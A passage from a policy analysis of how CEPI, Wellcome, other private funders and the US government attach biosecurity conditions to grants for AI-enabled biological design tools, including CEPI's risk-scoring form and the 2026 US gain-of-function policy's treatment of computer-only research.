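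Applicants also rate, again from 1 to 4, how far the tool would lower the barrier to harm for someone with little training. This question covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse, so it combines biosafety with biosecurity. A model that needs specialist knowledge to run might score high on the first question and low on this one. Adding a chatbot that explains the model's results could raise the second score without changing the model.

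The **autonomy** score runs from 1, for a tool that relies entirely on human instructions, to 4, for one that operates with little or no human guidance. Autonomy differs from the other measures because it isn't a harm in itself. Software that adjusts the temperature in a vaccine factory could be highly autonomous and of no use to an attacker. The score is more informative for a tool that could also do damage, because with greater autonomy people would have fewer chances to notice a problem and stop it.

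Applicants rate their tool's benefits against its risks on a five-point scale, where 1 means the benefits greatly outweigh the risks, 3 means they are about equal, and 5 means the risks greatly outweigh the benefits. They consider whether the tool would speed up CEPI's work on preparing for epidemics. Applicants have an obvious reason to rate their own tools generously, and few would submit an application with a score of 4 or 5.

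For help with the scores, CEPI refers applicants to outside guidance, including the risk index from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It does not provide worked examples of its own.

### Open release and safeguards

Below the fourth question, CEPI asks whether the tool will be publicly available and "fully open-source". Applicants who answer yes must justify it, but those who plan to keep the tool private need not give a reason. The commitments on protein design make openness the default, so the burden is on those who want to restrict access to justify it. A team can satisfy both by publishing a low-risk tool and explaining the decision.

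The form offers three levels of access: fully open-source code, an open interface, or an interface restricted to certain users. It doesn't mention model weights. A developer could publish the code but keep the trained weights private, so that others would have to retrain the model before using it, or release the weights with very little code. These choices have quite different consequences for misuse, so CEPI would have to work out from the written description which one the applicant meant.

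Applicants also describe the other safeguards:

- whether they left the training data unfiltered, excluded harmful data or used only selected data
- any guardrails in the tool's programming interface
- their own safety tests, including attempts to get around the guardrails
- tests by outsiders
- other measures, such as cybersecurity and physical controls

Applicants must say whether their proposal includes and budgets for testing the tool's safety and security. CEPI may provide extra money to reduce risks where it considers this necessary. Without that money, a small team might have to choose between a proper evaluation and a few more months of research.

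CEPI sets no minimum for any of these safeguards. An applicant could report unfiltered data, open code and no outside tests, and the form would still be complete. It would then be up to CEPI's reviewers to object. The lack of a minimum partly reflects the lack of established best practices for biosecurity in biological AI tools, which CEPI acknowledges when describing the safeguards for its own AI system, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine.

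### A worked example

Suppose a small company wants CEPI to fund a model that suggests changes to a viral surface protein, so that a vaccine can protect against more variants. The company will make some of the suggested proteins and test them in a laboratory, but it will not handle live virus. Only approved vaccine researchers will be able to use the model.

In the project table, the company answers yes to laboratory work and no to the question about a VEEPP. It then gives the following scores:

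- 3 for use by experts, because the model might be moderately more helpful to a skilled person than existing tools
- 2 for use by non-experts, because it is hard to use without training
- 2 for autonomy, because scientists choose the targets and check the results
- 2 for benefit against risk, because the benefits moderately outweigh the risks

Its safeguards are restricted access, the exclusion of the most sensitive training data and an outside evaluation before anyone else may use the model.

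The company now fills in the residual-risk table, which covers the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The table has five rows, each scored from 1 to 5, and a space for an overall rating. The company decides that its safeguards reduce the score for likelihood of harm from 3 to 2 and the score for lowering the barrier from 2 to 1. Two other scores stay the same. The row for laboratory work allows only 1 for no or 5 for yes, so the company must enter 5.

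A second company proposes a model for the same purpose, but plans no laboratory work and wants to release the model openly. Its proposal has fewer safeguards, so its scores for harm are higher. The last three rows below combine the scores in three simple ways, none of which is on CEPI's form.

| Residual risk | Restricted model with laboratory tests | Open model without laboratory work |
|---|---:|---:|
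| Laboratory work | 5 | 1 |
| Likelihood of harm | 2 | 3 |
| Lower barrier to harm | 1 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |
| Benefit against risk | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.4** | **2.4** |
| **Middle score** | **2** | **3** |
| **Highest score** | **5** | **3** |

CEPI states no rule for combining the scores into an overall rating, so the form allows three different results. The two projects rate as equally risky if CEPI takes the average score, the open model rates as riskier if it takes the middle score, and the restricted model rates as riskier if it takes the highest.

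### Problems with the scoring

The row for laboratory work causes much of the problem. If the first company cancelled its tests, its average would fall from 2.4 to 1.6 and its highest score from 5 to 2, although the model and its users would be the same. The company would also lose its best way to find out whether the vaccine designs work. The row does not distinguish between a test on a harmless protein fragment and an experiment with a dangerous virus. An applicant also cannot lower the score by using a safer laboratory, even though the table is about the risk left after safeguards.

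Asking about laboratory work makes sense because a team that can build what its model designs is closer to a physical product than a team with only a computer. But if the model is released openly, many other people could build its designs, and the table has no row for that. CEPI could leave laboratory work out of the rating and instead use it as a separate flag that brings in a biosafety reviewer.

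The change of scale could also lead applicants to score the same risk differently. The questions on experts, non-experts and autonomy have four possible scores, but the corresponding rows in the residual-risk table have five, which CEPI does not describe. Two applicants with no effective safeguards might both score 4 on a question because their tools significantly increase the likelihood of harm. One might then copy the 4 into the table, while the other enters 5 because it is the highest score there. The first applicant's tool would look safer than the second's.

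Adding up the rows would also count some risks more than once, because the score for benefit against risk already includes the likelihood of harm, which has its own row.

CEPI may never have meant anyone to do arithmetic with the scores. The table has a space for comments, and reviewers can read the applicant's explanations before judging. A formula might look more precise than it was, particularly as CEPI has no record of past projects to test it against. These are fair reasons to leave the final rating to experts, but less convincing reasons to have no thresholds, because applicants can't tell which ratings would lead to further scrutiny. CEPI says its project leaders must consult the biosecurity team about "higher risk projects", but the form doesn't define them.

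### The signature and CEPI's decision

The lead scientist signs a statement that the form accurately summarises the work, the tool's capabilities and the team's assessment of the risks. The statement also commits the team to telling CEPI about any change in the assessed risks "as soon as reasonably possible".

CEPI relies on other project documents, not the signature, to commit the team to the safeguards it has listed. It says that project descriptions should include the safeguards and limitations, and that its staff should monitor them during the grant. Every project should also regularly update its risk register, a running list of risks, and report to the Joint Monitoring and Advisory Group that oversees it.

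CEPI's biosecurity team and one of its scientific or technical teams then review the form. They can choose from five outcomes:

1. CEPI needs more information before it can make an assessment.
2. CEPI rejects the proposal because the tool, the activity or the planned safeguards are unacceptable.
3. The level of risk calls for further evaluation within CEPI's governance.
4. CEPI agrees in principle, but requires additional oversight and a way of tracking the risks before it releases any money.
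5. CEPI accepts the proposal with the information and safeguards already provided.

The first company in the example might receive the fourth outcome, with its outside evaluation entered in the risk register as a task to complete. It might equally receive the fifth, since its safeguards are already fairly strong. The second company would probably have to defend its plan for open release. CEPI doesn't link any outcome to a score, so neither company could work out its outcome in advance.

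CEPI can use the form before or after an award, in full or in part. If CEPI first sees the form halfway through a project, a rejection could stop work it has already paid for.

### What happens to those who break the rules

Neither form includes a penalty for a false score, a missing safeguard or a late report. CEPI's clearest published sanctions are for applicants. In its *Call for Proposals* (2026) for vaccines against Bundibugyo virus, which is related to Ebola virus and caused an outbreak in central Africa this year, CEPI reserves the right to disqualify anyone who misrepresents anything in a proposal. It can also make a partial award or none. An applicant who knowingly hid a tool's capabilities would risk losing the whole grant.

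After an award, CEPI needs a contract to make the policy binding. Shallcross and Hebbeler say the policy will become part of CEPI's Third Party Code, a set of rules for the organisations it works with. They say CEPI expected the new version to take effect in mid-2026. They planned to apply the policy to new awardees first, while also working with existing partners.

CEPI's call for Bundibugyo vaccines sets firmer conditions on animal research than on biosecurity. CEPI lists the Biosecurity Policy among the policies that give partners "further guidance". It sends certain animal research proposals to an outside body, the UK's National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction of Animals in Research, and uses the advice when it decides on funding and drafts the terms of a grant. It also states that following the centre's principles is a condition of funding. The call has no equivalent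 outside reviewer for biosecurity, although the AI form allows CEPI to bring one in.

There is no public record of CEPI refusing, suspending or ending an award under the Biosecurity Policy. The policy is only a few months old, so this doesn't mean that CEPI is unwilling to enforce it.

### Has anyone used the AI form?

CEPI seems not to have finished the form before publishing it. The introduction has an empty placeholder where a link to the policy should be, and the question about the budget for safety tests breaks off mid-sentence. In April 2026, CEPI's page of biosecurity forms still listed the AI template as "in development", along with a presentation on how to complete it. In its compliance form from the same month, CEPI was already telling partners to fill in the template.

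CEPI could naturally have used it in its *Call for Proposals* (2026), issued in June for evidence on Bundibugyo virus. The call had one workstream for epidemic modelling, with priority for AI methods, and another for laboratory and clinical studies of existing vaccines. CEPI told the laboratory applicants that it would judge their biosafety and biosecurity measures. The criteria for the modellers cover matters such as access to data, experience of outbreaks and the ability to produce results quickly, but not biosafety or biosecurity.

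The call lists the Biosecurity Policy but doesn't name the AI form. CEPI may still have put some of the form's questions in the separate application template, as the form allows.

The omission probably did little harm in this case. Most of the modelling CEPI wanted was about how the disease spreads, for example how many people would fall ill or where to run a vaccine trial. Such models don't design proteins or predict viral sequences, and public health agencies benefit from checking and reusing them, so CEPI encouraged open-source tools and required grantees to share their models with CEPI and relevant partners. An applicant who also wanted to use viral genomes would have found it harder to work out what to declare, because the call doesn't specify when the AI assessment applies.

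### An award to an AI startup

CEPI funded AI developers before it had these rules. On July 8, 2024, it announced an award of $1.1 million to the company Apriori Bio for Octavia, a platform that uses AI to help design vaccines that still work as a virus changes (CEPI, 2024).

Apriori first measures in the laboratory how well large collections of viral variants bind to human cells and evade the immune response. It then uses machine learning to map which mutations would be most likely to help a virus escape immunity, so that vaccine designers can prepare for those variants before they appear. Apriori had already tried the method on COVID-19, and the CEPI award extended it to H3N2 influenza.

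CEPI later wrote its form for projects much like this one. Octavia predicts the effects of changes in viral sequences, so Apriori would have to complete the form under the April 2026 instruction if it applied today. The project's laboratory measurements would give it a 5 in the first row of the residual-risk table. Reviewers would also want to know who could use the platform and how much of the map Apriori intended to publish.

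In 2024, CEPI announced that Apriori would publish the project's results and related data openly so that other scientists could use them. It made no such promise about the platform. CEPI said its new biosecurity department was supporting the work, but it didn't describe a risk assessment, restrictions on the data or any other biosecurity condition. The grant agreement, which is not public, may have included some.

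The award does show that a funder like CEPI can get a venture-backed startup to accept conditions. Apriori accepted CEPI's terms on equitable access and open publication in return for a fairly small sum. It is not known whether Apriori would have accepted a biosecurity review as readily, or whether CEPI has since asked it, as an existing partner, to complete the AI form.

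## What do Wellcome and other private funders require?

Wellcome applies its biosecurity rules to every project it funds, including purely computational ones. CEPI has a separate form for AI projects, but Wellcome covers AI in a general policy. Its applicants therefore have to work out how duties written mostly for laboratories apply to a model.

Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* explicitly covers computational and AI research that could pose such risks, along with the modification of pathogens and the study of "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Unlike NTI's guidance for funders, the policy has no exclusion for in silico research. It also covers the dual-use implications of findings, data, technologies and publications, so it applies to a finished model as well as the research behind it.

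Wellcome's definition of biosecurity covers the protection of biological materials, which would leave out most software. AI models instead come under "research misuse", which Wellcome defines as work that "could enable, facilitate, or accelerate harmful application of biological knowledge or tools". Read literally, that includes well-intentioned work, since almost any good protein design model could enable some harm. Wellcome presumably means that researchers must manage such work, not that they have done anything wrong. But the definition has no threshold, so developers must decide for themselves which models are risky enough to mention.

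### What institutions must do

One of Wellcome's conditions requires a university or company to demonstrate that it has considered how to ensure the responsible use of emerging technologies that pose a biological risk, "such as AI-enabled biological design tools". The requirement is mild. Wellcome does not specify what counts as a demonstration, and an institution could probably satisfy it with committee minutes or a page in its research policy. The condition does not require it to test a tool or restrict who gets it. The word "use" also fits a laboratory running somebody else's model better than a group building its own.

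The other duties are firmer, but Wellcome wrote most of them for laboratories. Institutions must have proper containment facilities, train the people who handle biological agents, make a person or committee responsible for biological risks throughout each project, and have a process for reporting incidents and near misses. A few duties also cover computing, including managing biological data and complying with cybersecurity standards.

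At a minimum, institutions must align with nine international agreements and standards, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization's laboratory biosafety manual. None of the nine is a standard specifically for AI models. Wellcome says it will take local circumstances and an institution's capacity into account.

### What researchers must do

Suppose a university group wants to build a model that designs proteins to neutralise snake venom. The group plans to train it on many toxin sequences, and somebody might use the finished model to design toxins instead.

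The group must point out this risk in its application, explain how it has considered lower-risk methods, and justify any higher-risk approach as scientifically necessary. Wellcome's examples of lower-risk methods include in silico models, which are an alternative to experiments on a live virus but little help to a team whose whole project is a model. The group could still compare versions of its model, for instance by considering whether it would work nearly as well without the most dangerous toxins in its training data.

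Wellcome requires the group to assess the project's risks before starting work and to get independent expert advice on its plan for managing them. This is stricter than UKRI, which only encourages institutions to seek such advice. But Wellcome does not require the adviser to understand AI. It suggests a local biosafety committee as one possible source of advice, and a committee that mostly deals with containment may know very little about machine learning.

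During the project, the group must keep reassessing the risks and report any significant change to its oversight committee and to Wellcome. For example, it would have to report that a model had proved unexpectedly good at designing working toxins. Researchers must also report "unanticipated high-risk phenotypes", meaning dangerous new traits in an organism. Models don't have phenotypes, so AI developers have to decide which changes are significant enough to report under the general duty.

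The policy has no rule on how the group may release the model, and it does not mention open weights or managed access. It also does not explain how Wellcome weighs a declared risk or when it would refuse an application.

Wellcome generally favours openness. Its *Sample application Biology of Fungal Adaptation* (2024) requires applicants to plan to make data, software and materials available with as few restrictions as possible. Applicants then choose between sharing their outputs, protecting or commercialising them, doing both, or marking the question as not applicable. None of these options fits a group that wants to keep its model's weights private for safety reasons, although the group could give its reasons in the written plan.

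Wellcome pays for some of the work these duties create. A grant can include biosafety and biosecurity training, travel to training that is unavailable locally, and staff time for managing biological risks if the institution has no established arrangements for this. That could help a small group pay for a specialist. The list does not include testing a model for dangerous capabilities or running a system to check users, which are likely to be the larger costs for an AI developer. CEPI's offer of extra money to reduce risks is broader.

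### When did Wellcome add AI?

Wellcome's policy is undated, but Wellcome most likely added the AI wording by the end of September 2025. In April 2024 its website still carried *Managing risks of research misuse*, in which BBSRC, MRC and the Wellcome Trust summarize their 2015 statement without mentioning AI. The current wording was online by August 24, 2026.

Wellcome's *Responsible conduct of research* guidelines, last updated on September 30, 2025, are the best clue to a narrower date. That update removed a passage on synthetic DNA and RNA because the new misuse policy covered it, so the policy seems to have existed by then. However, Wellcome could have added the lines on AI in a later version.

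If the September date is right, Wellcome had an AI condition a few months before CEPI did. BBSRC and MRC also replaced the 2015 statement, citing advances in AI as one reason, and planned to add a new application question in early 2026. Their announcement, UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, does not mention Wellcome. The three funders had acted together on misuse since 2005 but now appear to have separate rules.

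Wellcome asked applicants about misuse before it mentioned AI. Its October 2024 form for research on fungi had a section called "Risks of research misuse". The same section appears in a November 2025 form, which Mahidol University in Thailand circulated to its staff in *ประชาสัมพันธ์ทุนวิจัย Genomics in Context Awards* (2026). That form was for projects combining genomics with the humanities, social sciences and bioethics, so Wellcome does not reserve the section for laboratories that handle pathogens. Under the new policy, applicants should consider AI, among other things, when they complete the section.

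An applicant could still miss this, because on July 28, 2026, Wellcome's *Grant conditions* index page described its misuse policy as the old joint statement with BBSRC and MRC. Wellcome may not have updated the description, but the page mentioned AI only in connection with using it to write an application.

### What Wellcome can do about a breach

Grantees must comply with Wellcome's funding policies as well as its grant conditions, so the policies' duties on AI are binding. During an audit, Wellcome may also ask about its guidelines on responsible conduct, but it won't punish an institution for falling short of them.

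Wellcome can act against a researcher or an institution that breaches a funding policy set out in the award letter. Its sanctions range from a warning to withdrawing the money left in a grant. They depend on the severity of the breach, and Wellcome may be more lenient with grantees who report the problem themselves. It also audits institutions from time to time. An audit might reveal an undeclared risk, but only if the auditors looked at the project closely enough to recognise it.

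Wellcome gives examples of when it might use each measure, such as fraud, bullying or failure to publish research outputs openly. None is explicitly about biosecurity, although a "potentially serious risk to others" could include a dangerous tool. No example clearly covers an AI developer who shares too much.

Having these powers does not show that Wellcome has enforced its AI wording. Wellcome publishes yearly results on grantees' compliance with its clinical trials policy, but its index of grant conditions lists no such results for research misuse. Similar figures would show how many applicants declare a misuse risk and how often Wellcome asks for changes.

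### Building an AI tool is different from writing with one

A funder's "AI policy" often covers whether applicants may use a chatbot to write their proposals and how to keep reviewers from pasting confidential applications into one. Such a policy does not address biosecurity.

Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare substantial uses of generative AI in preparing their applications, such as developing a hypothesis or writing code, but not translation or help with their English. Wellcome collects the answers for monitoring and does not use them to assess the proposal. A biologist who wrote an application for a toxin design model without AI help would have nothing to declare under this policy, but would have to declare the model's risks under the misuse policy.

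Biohub, the research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, sets no condition on building biological AI tools in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative AI Tools in Grant Applications*. Its grantees may well build such tools, since Biohub describes its scientific goals as being "at the intersection of AI and biology". The guidelines cover how applicants and reviewers use AI, not biosecurity. They encourage applicants to use generative AI tools and do not require them to disclose it. Reviewers may use approved software to summarise proposals but not to score them.

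### Funders that pay for safety research

Some private funders support research into the dangers of AI in biology. Their grantees may need biosecurity conditions more than most, because testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon may produce information useful for making one.

The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists launched in 2023, has published grant conditions that address biosecurity. In November 2024 it invited proposals on biosecurity and AI, including studies of how chatbots might help people use biological design tools. It planned to fund eight to ten projects at $350,000 to $600,000 each. Universities, non-profits, independent researchers and some companies could apply.

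The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) required each proposal to set out safety protocols for the research itself and for what others might do with the findings. Applicants had to explain how they would store sensitive data and results and who would have access to them during the project. They also needed a procedure for handling security-sensitive discoveries, particularly unexpected ones.

One of the fund's conditions barred researchers from misleading contract laboratories or automated "cloud" laboratories without the laboratories' informed consent. A team might want to mislead a laboratory to test whether it would notice a dangerous order.

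The AI Safety Fund preferred researchers to release their work under open-source licences. If unrestricted access could cause harm, applicants could justify limiting it in their proposal, and evaluators would judge whether they had struck a sensible balance. CEPI instead expects applicants who want open release to justify it. A team that hadn't thought much about the question would therefore tend towards publishing its tool under the AI Safety Fund's terms and restricting it under CEPI's.

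The fund used these requirements to choose among proposals, so it could presumably reject an applicant for a weak safety plan. It also required applicants to confirm that they could sign its grant agreement, and provided a template for them to check before applying.

Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder of biosecurity, expected to award more than $100 million in the field in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited work on AI safeguards, including tests of whether models could help experts create dangerous new pathogens. Such tests could produce hazardous findings, but the call set no biosecurity conditions for the people running them. Applicants first submitted a summary of at most 500 words, and those selected would send more details for an investigation expected to take one or two months. Coefficient Giving could raise biosecurity during the investigation or put conditions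 in the grant agreement. It also paid for NTI's guidance to funders, so it is clearly aware of the issue.

### How the private funders compare

The table separates three requirements a funder might set for someone building an AI tool: a review of the project, a written risk statement and a limit on access. "No published condition found" applies only to the document named in that row, and the funder's grant agreement may still contain a condition.

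| Funder | Document and date | Does it name AI tools? | Review | Risk statement | Access safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | Misuse policy, undated (probably by September 2025) | Yes | Researchers must seek independent advice | Required in the application | No published condition found |
| CEPI | Biosecurity Policy, December 2025; AI form, February 2026 | Yes | CEPI staff review the form and may require an outside evaluation | Required, with scores | CEPI may require one |
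| AI Safety Fund | Call for proposals, November 2024 | Yes | Evaluators judge the safety plan | Required in the proposal | Applicants may propose one if they justify it |
| Coefficient Giving | Call for proposals, closed May 2026 | Yes, as a subject for research | No published condition found | No published condition found | No published condition found |
| Biohub | Guidelines on AI in applications, undated | Only tools for writing and reviewing applications | No published condition found | No published condition found | No published condition found |
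| Sentinel Bio | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Gates Foundation | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
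| AI companies' own grants and computing credits | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

The rows marked "not examined" are not evidence that a funder has or lacks biosecurity conditions. They include some of the largest private funders of biology, so the table does not show how common such conditions are.

All the funders with published conditions ask for a risk statement, which is easy to request and works for software as well as laboratory research. They differ most on access, and only CEPI explicitly reserves the right to impose a restriction that the applicant did not propose. Shallcross and Hebbeler of CEPI think funders should define baseline expectations. The published conditions suggest that a shared baseline would, for now, ask applicants to describe the risk and plan for it.

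An AI company that gives a biologist credits to use a model on its own servers can impose conditions in a way that a charity cannot, because it can monitor the work and cut off access later. If it instead pays for computing time and the biologist trains a separate model, it has no such control once the biologist has downloaded the weights, so it would need, like a charity, to include a condition on releasing the model in the award itself.

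## What do public funders require, and do their rules cover work done only on computers?

The US policy of July 2026 does not stop a university from using a federal grant to build a model that designs new viruses, as long as the work is done only on computers and involves no foreign "entity of concern". If the university also plans to make one of those viruses, the government may send the project to independent reviewers or refuse to fund it. UKRI, the British funding body, instead asks applicants about misuse and leaves its reviewers to judge the answers.

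Public funders' rules are especially important because these funders provide so much money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, describes itself in its *Request for Comment* (2026) as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 one

In 2023 the federal rules on dangerous pathogen research did not cover computational work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was revising them and asked for comments on a category for computational models that could lead to the design of enhanced pathogens or toxins. The think tank Institute for Progress supported the category in its reply, *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023). It also asked the government to specify which tools should face limits on public access, such as algorithms likely to be used to predict how virulent or transmissible a pathogen is,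 and said developers should reconsider publishing the most advanced biological design tools as open source.

The government's revised policy, issued in May 2024, covered dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Its scope still depended on biological agents, toxins and defined kinds of research, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon paper without peer review. An AI-generated protein design came under the policy only if it became part of covered research on such an agent. Someone who only trained a model apparently had no binding duty.

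The 2024 policy had little time to bind anyone. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Two days later, NIH withdrew the notice that had put the 2024 policy into effect for its grantees and stopped accepting applications for such research (*Implementation Update*, 2025). On June 18, NIH (2025) gave grantees until the end of the month to search their ongoing projects for any such research the agency had missed, including unfunded collaborations.

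Manlangit and colleagues point out that Executive Order 14292 has no provision aimed at the outputs of protein design models. The earlier Executive Order 14110 directed agencies to assess biosecurity risks from AI, but the new administration revoked it in January 2025.

### What the government will not pay for

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, and came out eight days later. It supersedes the 2024 policy and three older documents going back to 2012. Those older rules relied heavily on lists of agents and types of experiment, while the new policy focuses on what an experiment could produce. In *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, the law firm Butler Snow considers this the most important conceptual change.

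Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function work if it meets both parts of a test. It must use a biological agent and seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
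5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses in agricultural trade. An experiment that changes the host range of a harmless laboratory virus could therefore meet the first part of the test but not the second.

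The policy sorts research into four groups. The last column below applies its wording to a project with no laboratory work.

| Type of research | Federal funding | Computer-only project |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Barred | Not barred |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed after independent review | No review unless the team plans to make or modify an agent |
| Research involving an entity of concern | Barred | Barred |
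| Other risky research abroad, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment | Unclear |

Computational work falls outside the top two rows mainly because of how the policy defines a biological agent. The definition covers microorganisms, infectious material, toxins and harmful components of any of these, but not a file of viral sequences. CEPI's policy, by contrast, counts genetic sequence data as biological materials.

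### When a design brings a project under the policy

The policy applies to in silico research when a proposal "includes plans to create or modify a biological agent" that results from the computational work and would meet either gain-of-function definition. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Such research expressly includes building models and software, and using them to design novel forms of biological agents.

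Whether a project needs review therefore depends on whether the team plans to make something, not on the quality of the design or the danger of the model that produced it. A team that intends to build a weak model's designs in a dangerous virus can come under review even if the designs probably won't work. Developing a far better model can fall outside the review requirement if the team intends only to publish the model.

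Research that is not prohibited may still be subject to the rules. The U.S. Government defines life sciences research to include genomics, proteomics and bioinformatics, and every lead scientist who applies for federal money for such research must state in writing whether it meets the gain-of-function definitions. Modelling groups therefore seem to need to make the same declaration as virologists. Each year, the independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that say research does not meet the definitions.

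Auditing the declaration probably won't catch many worrying models, because an auditor would compare it with a definition that requires a biological agent, and a modeller can truthfully say that none is involved. The policy's definition of societal consequences does mention information hazards, but it applies only to research with an agent.

### Who is an entity of concern?

Research involves an entity of concern in either of these cases:

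- it takes place in a country of concern
- an institution or individual of concern conducts it outside the United States

The policy itself names no country, institution or person. It gives the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of state, agriculture and health 120 days to establish a list, which they must publish "as appropriate" and review at least once a year. Applicants must name their key personnel and those people's institutions, and funding agencies must check the names before the award and whenever the names change.

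This is the policy's only bar on computational research, and it applies regardless of what a model can do. For example, a US university can't use federal money to build a model for designing detergent enzymes if a programmer at a listed foreign institute writes part of the code there. If the university instead builds a model for designing viruses without a foreign partner, it may publish the weights, and the listed institute can download them. The policy doesn't mention downloads, but it would be hard to argue that research "involves" everyone who later uses it.

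The definition covers a scientist who counts as an individual of concern only for work conducted outside the United States. The same person writing the same code in a US laboratory would not trigger it, unless another research security rule applied.

### A group to watch AI

The policy also directs OSTP to set up an interagency group to follow developments where AI and biology meet, including research done only on computers. The policy doesn't specify which agencies will join, when the group must first meet or whether it will publish anything, and it gives the group no power over grants. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review how the technology is used and developed, which is more than the policy's text provides for.

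The group could still help by telling OSTP if the policy's treatment of computational work becomes outdated. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and consider new risks from technology each time. Four years is a long time in this field, since researchers have already used genome language models to design working bacteriophages.

The separate body that reviews individual proposals may also need help with AI. Its members must cover more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The required fields do not include machine learning or computational biology, although the body can add others it considers relevant.

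### One model, with and without a laboratory

Suppose a university group asks NIH to fund training a model on published sequences from animal viruses. The model will predict which changes to a virus's surface protein would let it infect human cells, so that health agencies know which viruses to watch. The group will release the weights openly and do no laboratory work.

The lead scientist decides that the project uses no biological agent and declares that it is not gain-of-function research. The university's designated contact certifies that the application is accurate. NIH checks the declaration and looks for entities of concern among the staff and collaborators. If it finds none, the policy requires nothing more, so nobody has to ask whether the model needs its most sensitive training data or whether the weights should be public. An NIH official could ask anyway, but the research group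 wouldn't break the policy by having no answer.

If the group also wants to build the model's highest-ranked variants in live virus and test whether they infect human cells, it is proposing to modify a biological agent and seeking a change in the agent's host range. If the resulting virus could cause a serious outbreak, the work is dangerous gain-of-function research, and no federal agency may fund it.

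The group might redesign the experiment and put the altered proteins on particles that cannot reproduce. This is much safer, and may fall outside the definitions altogether. If the lead scientist thinks it might still be potential gain-of-function research, the project goes through these steps:

1. The scientist and the university's review committee, which has at least five members with relevant expertise, weigh the risks and benefits before the group applies.
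2. If NIH is considering the proposal for funding, they write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include any changes to the experiments needed to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
3. The independent review body makes a recommendation to NIH, ideally within 90 days.
4. If NIH makes the award, the group accepts the mitigation plan as a term of funding and the committee checks compliance at least once a year.
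5. If the work ever appears to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the group must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The mitigation plan could also cover the model, because the policy's suggested safeguards include cybersecurity, limits on transferring technology and careful handling of information. Reviewers could therefore ask the group to keep the model's weights private in this project, although they had no say over the same model in the computer-only project.

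The group could also avoid the review by leaving the laboratory work to someone else. If a privately funded startup downloads the model and builds the viruses, the policy only "strongly encourages" the startup to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect its later eligibility for federal money. This is harder to do within one university, because an institution that takes federal life science funding must look for gain-of-function research funded by other sources and report it every year.

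### How much of the policy is in force?

The penalties, as written, are severe. Agencies may revoke funding and bar a scientist or institution from federal life science funding for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which could expose them to claims under the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution.

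Agencies must write these terms into contracts and grants before they can rely on them, and they have 180 days from the policy's issue, until mid-January 2027, to do so. The deadline for implementation guidance is less clear, because the policy gives 180 days in one place and 120 in another. NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day deadline, which fell on November 17. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for agency guidance.

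So far, NIH has clearly enforced only the suspension under the 2025 order. Projects that NIH or its grantees flagged as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research were to stay on hold until NIH had set its own requirements. The suspension affects laboratories working with pathogens and does not show how NIH would handle a modelling group that made a false declaration.

The guidance will have to make the definitions easier to apply. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective, defined criteria for what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. Without such criteria, two universities could easily reach different conclusions about the redesigned experiment above.

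NIH's other proposed reform this year would again exclude work done only on computers. It would replace NIH's long-standing guidelines on genetic engineering with a broader biosafety policy that would also be a term of award. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the draft covers biomedical research "in laboratory settings" with known or potential biohazards. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and NIH has not yet finalised the draft.

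### Buying DNA with federal money

Federal grantees face a condition once they order DNA that a model has designed. Synthesis screening started as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that companies began working on safeguards after researchers chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. In April 2024 OSTP made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal life science funding, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

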